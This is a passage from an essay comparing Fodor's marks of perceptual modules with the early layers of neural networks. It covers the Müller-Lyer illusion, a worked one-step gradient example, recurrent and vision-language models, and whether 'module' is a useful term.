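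The square-corner explanation also fits the data poorly. Only two of the non-Western groups lived mainly in round houses. South African mine workers, who worked among rails and other built structures, were among the least susceptible. In a 1905 study, the most susceptible people were the Urali and Sholaga of India, who lived in thatched huts in the jungle and showed a stronger illusion than English participants.

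Amir and Firestone also collected five kinds of evidence that the illusion doesn't come from Western surroundings:

- Many animals seem to have it. Guppies raised among gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food, and then chose the line that looks longer to people.
- In photographs of natural landscapes, lines with open fins tend to correspond to physically longer things than lines with arrowheads do. Adding buildings to the collection makes no difference.
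- The illusion works with semicircles, dots or faces in place of the fins.
- It works by touch. When blindfolded people traced raised lines, the line with arrowheads had to be 30 per cent longer to feel equal, compared with 28 per cent for sight.
- Nine children in India, blind with cataracts apparently since birth, had surgery between the ages of 8 and 16. In tests soon after the bandages came off, every child chose the usual line in every version.

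This evidence is a strong case against a cause peculiar to some cultures, but most of it is compatible with learning. If natural landscapes contain the relevant pattern, any sighted animal could learn it from its surroundings, although evolution could equally have built it in, as Amir and Firestone suspect. The children with cataracts and people blind from birth are better evidence against learning from sight. People blind from birth feel the touch version of the illusion as strongly as sighted people do. The children were asked only which line looked longer, so their answers can't show how strong the illusion was, and some of them may have been able to tell light from dark before surgery.

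Other differences between cultures may be more robust. *Culture literally changes how we see the world* (Rogers, 2025) describes a study of the Coffer illusion, a pattern that people can see as either rectangles or circles. In the study, 96 per cent of Himba participants in rural Namibia saw circles first, while 97 per cent of participants in the United States and Britain saw rectangles. Because the pattern is ambiguous, this difference could come from what people attend to, so it doesn't show that the Himba have different edge detectors.

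Even when experience changes vision, beliefs may not be what changes it. The philosopher Daniel Burnston argues that a belief can start perceptual learning but can't specify the ability that results. For example, a teacher can tell a trainee radiologist which two patches of an X-ray to compare, but the trainee has to follow that instruction with the eyesight they already have, and any new sensitivity comes from the practice. On this account, perceptual learning may depend on what people believe, but their beliefs don't directly change their perception.

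### One pass and one training step

A network with one pixel, x, one early weight, b, and one later weight, v, is enough to show how both kinds of influence work. Its early activation is bx and its output is vbx. Suppose two copies of the network both have x and b equal to 1, but v is 1 in copy A and −1 in copy B. The early activation is 1 in both copies because calculating bx does not involve v.

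Early layers in any plain feedforward network are also encapsulated from later layers. During a single pass, each layer's activations depend only on its own weights and the input from below, so later layers cannot affect earlier ones. Fodor needed illusions because no one had a complete wiring diagram of the visual system, and the persistence of an illusion is evidence about that unknown wiring. An engineer can establish encapsulation in a feedforward network from the program alone, so observing that an edge detector responds the same way whatever the later layers compute adds no further evidence.

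Now let the correct output be 2, and train both copies for one step with the loss ½(vbx − 2)². The gradient for b is

(vbx − 2) · v · x

In copy A this is (1 − 2) × 1 = −1, so b rises by η, the learning rate. In copy B it is (−1 − 2) × (−1) = 3, so b falls by 3η. Both copies started with the same early weight, pixel and correct answer, but b moved in opposite directions because the later weights differed.

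Backpropagation, which carries the error back down through the layers, thus gives every unfrozen early layer a gradient that depends on the task and on all the weights above it. During the next forward pass, the higher layers again cannot affect what the early layer computes. Fine-tuning is an example of this diachronic influence. Copies A and B meet Fodor's condition whenever they process an image, but their early weights could still end up completely different.

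A gradient isn't a belief, though. The later layers help set the direction of learning, but nothing in copy B describes what b should become. This fits Burnston's account fairly well.

We can also test networks by Fodor's standards for perceptual learning. He told Churchland to show that learning music theory, and not just listening to a lot of music, changes what people hear. For a network, the corresponding question is whether the labels change the early layers or exposure to the images is enough. Chowers and Weiss's results with random labels suggest that exposure accounts for much of what first layers have in common. But early layers can also learn from the task, since training on finer tilt judgements changed them more, even with the same kinds of patches.

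### The nine marks

Encapsulation is only one of Fodor's marks. The table compares all nine with the early layers of a plain feedforward image network.

| Mark | Do early layers have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject matter | Partly | They take only grids of pixels, but the same filters process photographs, paintings and X-rays |
| Mandatory operation | Yes | Every filter runs on every image |
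| Hidden intermediate steps | Often not | Skip connections can carry early signals to much later layers |
| Speed | Yes | So does the rest of the network |
| Encapsulation | Yes, during a pass | No later layer enters the calculation |
| Shallow outputs | Yes | Edges, colours, textures and curves |
| Fixed architecture | Yes, but not fixed weights | Training changes the numbers and leaves the layout alone |
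| Characteristic breakdown | Only partly | Damage to an early layer affects everything above it |
| Characteristic development | Partly | Similar filters often form early, but they form by learning |

Several of the positive entries mean less than they seem to. A filter runs on every image because the program has no instruction to skip it. In people, the same entry means that there is something they can't choose to do, such as hear their own language as noise. Some networks do switch filters on and off. In *AdaFilter*, for example, gates select filters based on the image, not on anything like a goal.

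Speed and shallow outputs don't distinguish the early layers from later ones either. Fodor counted a process as fast if it took half a second or less, and a whole image classifier can easily run in that time. He also counted a category as general as "dog" among the shallow outputs of visual object recognition. By these standards, the closest thing to a Fodorian module might be the entire network up to a fairly general label.

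Fixed architecture is the easiest of Fodor's marks to misread. It concerns dedicated brain circuits and doesn't imply that a network's filters keep their values. In a network, an engineer decides how many filters the first layer has, how wide they are and what they connect to, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves all of this alone. These choices limit what the layer can learn. For example, a 7-pixel filter can't detect a curve 120 pixels across, however long it is trained. Within those limits, training can turn a filter for vertical edges into one for horizontal edges, or into noise.

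The breakdowns Fodor had in mind were disorders such as the loss of colour vision or of the ability to recognise faces, which can leave other abilities intact. A network might lose its colour detectors in a similar way. But every later layer depends on the output of an early layer, so damage to a whole early layer affects them all, and Lee and colleagues could not compensate for it by retraining only the last layer. Damage to the last layer does not change the edge detectors.

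Characteristic development is the mark that comes closest to being an interesting discovery about networks. In many convolutional networks, early layers settle before later ones and end up with similar filters, though nobody programmed either result. But Fodor thought that a module develops according to an inborn pattern that experience mainly triggers, whereas early filters are shaped by the training images. The critical periods that Achille and colleagues found are closer to McCauley and Henrich's account of childhood, except that the lasting damage seems to be mainly in layers after the first few.

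### Networks without the guarantee

Early layers are guaranteed to be encapsulated only if signals move in one direction during a pass. A recurrent network runs for several steps on the same image and can feed a later layer's activations from one step into an early layer at the next. Suppose an early unit adds half of a later unit's activation from the previous step to its input from the image. A faint edge gives the early unit an activation of 0.2 at the first step. If the later unit then reaches 1 because the rest of the image looks like a beagle, the early unit's activation rises to 0.7 at the second step, even though its filter and the image haven't changed.

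Whether feedback makes much difference in a trained recurrent network is then an empirical question, as it is in the brain. The fibres Churchland describes connect later areas of the brain to earlier ones, but their existence doesn't show what they do. If feedback explains the late changes in the V4 recordings, an early stage might be closed to influence from later areas only for the first fraction of a second of its response.

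In models that combine images with text, whether the text can affect early vision depends on where the two are combined. OpenVLA's vision encoders finish processing the camera image before the language model combines the result with an instruction, so their activations for a given image are the same whether the instruction is to pick up a cup or to open a drawer. If a model instead puts words and image patches into the same transformer from the first block, attention can carry information from the words into the vectors for the patches. The words may then affect visual processing as early as the first block, but they can't affect the patch embedding, which processes each patch by itself before any attention takes place.

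Whether a question can affect the image's vectors also depends on the order of the tokens. In many language models, each token can draw only on those that come before it. A question placed after the image therefore can't affect the image's vectors at any layer, but with the same weights, a question placed before the image can.

An easy test is to give the model the same image with two different instructions and compare the early activations. If the layer is closed to text, the activations should be identical apart from rounding. Any larger difference shows that the text affects the layer, but not whether it improves or distorts what the layer detects.

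Some training methods are hard to classify as synchronic or diachronic influence. Lee and colleagues adapted early layers to unlabeled test images, using the network's own predictions to adjust the weights. If the network then classifies the same image again, its first prediction affects how its early layers process the image the second time. Predictions change the early layers only between passes, so the influence is diachronic if each pass is treated as a separate act of perception, but synchronic if all the passes leading to an answer are treated as one. McCauley and Henrich note a similar vagueness about people, since effects within a few seconds clearly count as synchronic and effects that take weeks as diachronic, but there is no agreed boundary in between.

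Batch normalisation is a smaller exception. During training, it rescales a layer's activations using averages over a whole batch of images, so an early layer's output for one photograph depends slightly on the others in the batch. This information comes from outside the input, though not from later layers. In ordinary use, the network normally uses stored averages instead, which removes the dependence on other images.

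### Three claims that need different evidence

"Early vision is fixed" can mean at least three things when someone says it about a network.

In a plain feedforward network, early layers are closed during inference because of how the network is wired. This can be checked by reading the program or, if the program is hard to follow, by comparing activations under different instructions. Neither a high CKA between activations before and after fine-tuning nor a large change in the weights bears on this, because training can transform a layer that is closed in every pass.

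Training can change early layers unless someone freezes them. CBR-Small's loss of Gabor filters is enough to show this, and a network's initial training also changes its early layers. Even if a layer stayed the same through a hundred fine-tuning runs, that wouldn't show that training can't change it, because a higher learning rate or a different task might change it in the next run.

**Early layers usually change little.** This depends on the kind of network and training, and can be tested only by comparing networks before and after further training. It holds for most of the convolutional networks that researchers have fine-tuned with low learning rates, but the shallow layers of one encoder in OpenVLA changed most. Fodor's argument gives no reason to expect either result. He suggested that human perception might be open to learning only within narrow limits, but gave no mechanism that would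 apply to gradient descent.

The Müller-Lyer illusion, which started the dispute, would be a poor test of any of the three. Amir and Firestone mention a computer model of the brain's object-recognition pathway that also shows the illusion, and take this as a sign that the illusion may come from the architecture of the visual system. Researchers could test this in networks by comparing an untrained network with copies trained only on images of forests or only on images of cities, an experiment that could not be done with children. The comparison would show whether the illusion depends on learning in networks, but not whether the early layers are closed during a pass, which the wiring already determines, or whether they would survive fine-tuning.

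### Is "module" a useful word here?

The word fits best when a frozen image encoder feeds a language model. The encoder takes only pixels, runs automatically, and produces output that doesn't depend on the prompt. The language model, which stores general knowledge and receives the instructions, is a plausible stand-in for Fodor's central systems. If a user tells the model that two lines are equal, the encoder's representation of them stays the same, even if the model's answer changes. This resembles Fodor's distinction between how things look and what people believe about them. Unfreezing the encoder for a round of fine-tuning wouldn't disqualify it as a module, since Fodor allowed modules to learn.

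The term "encapsulated" fits the early layers of an ordinary classifier much less well. In a feedforward network, no layer receives input from the layers above it, so the second-to-last layer is as encapsulated as the first. Encapsulation therefore gives no reason to separate the edge detectors from the layers that follow. It is also unclear what the early layers would be encapsulated from, since the higher layers of a classifier contain more detectors but nothing much like the beliefs and wishes that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to exclude from perception.

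The word "module" also misleads in practice, because programmers use it for almost any component of a network, including components that change at every training step. Readers who know the term from philosophy may expect inborn structure and take similarity measured after fine-tuning as confirmation of it. "Closed during a pass" and "frozen" are clearer because they specify what can't influence the layer and for how long. An early layer that changed only a little needs a different description, which should include the training it went through and the sense in which its features persisted.
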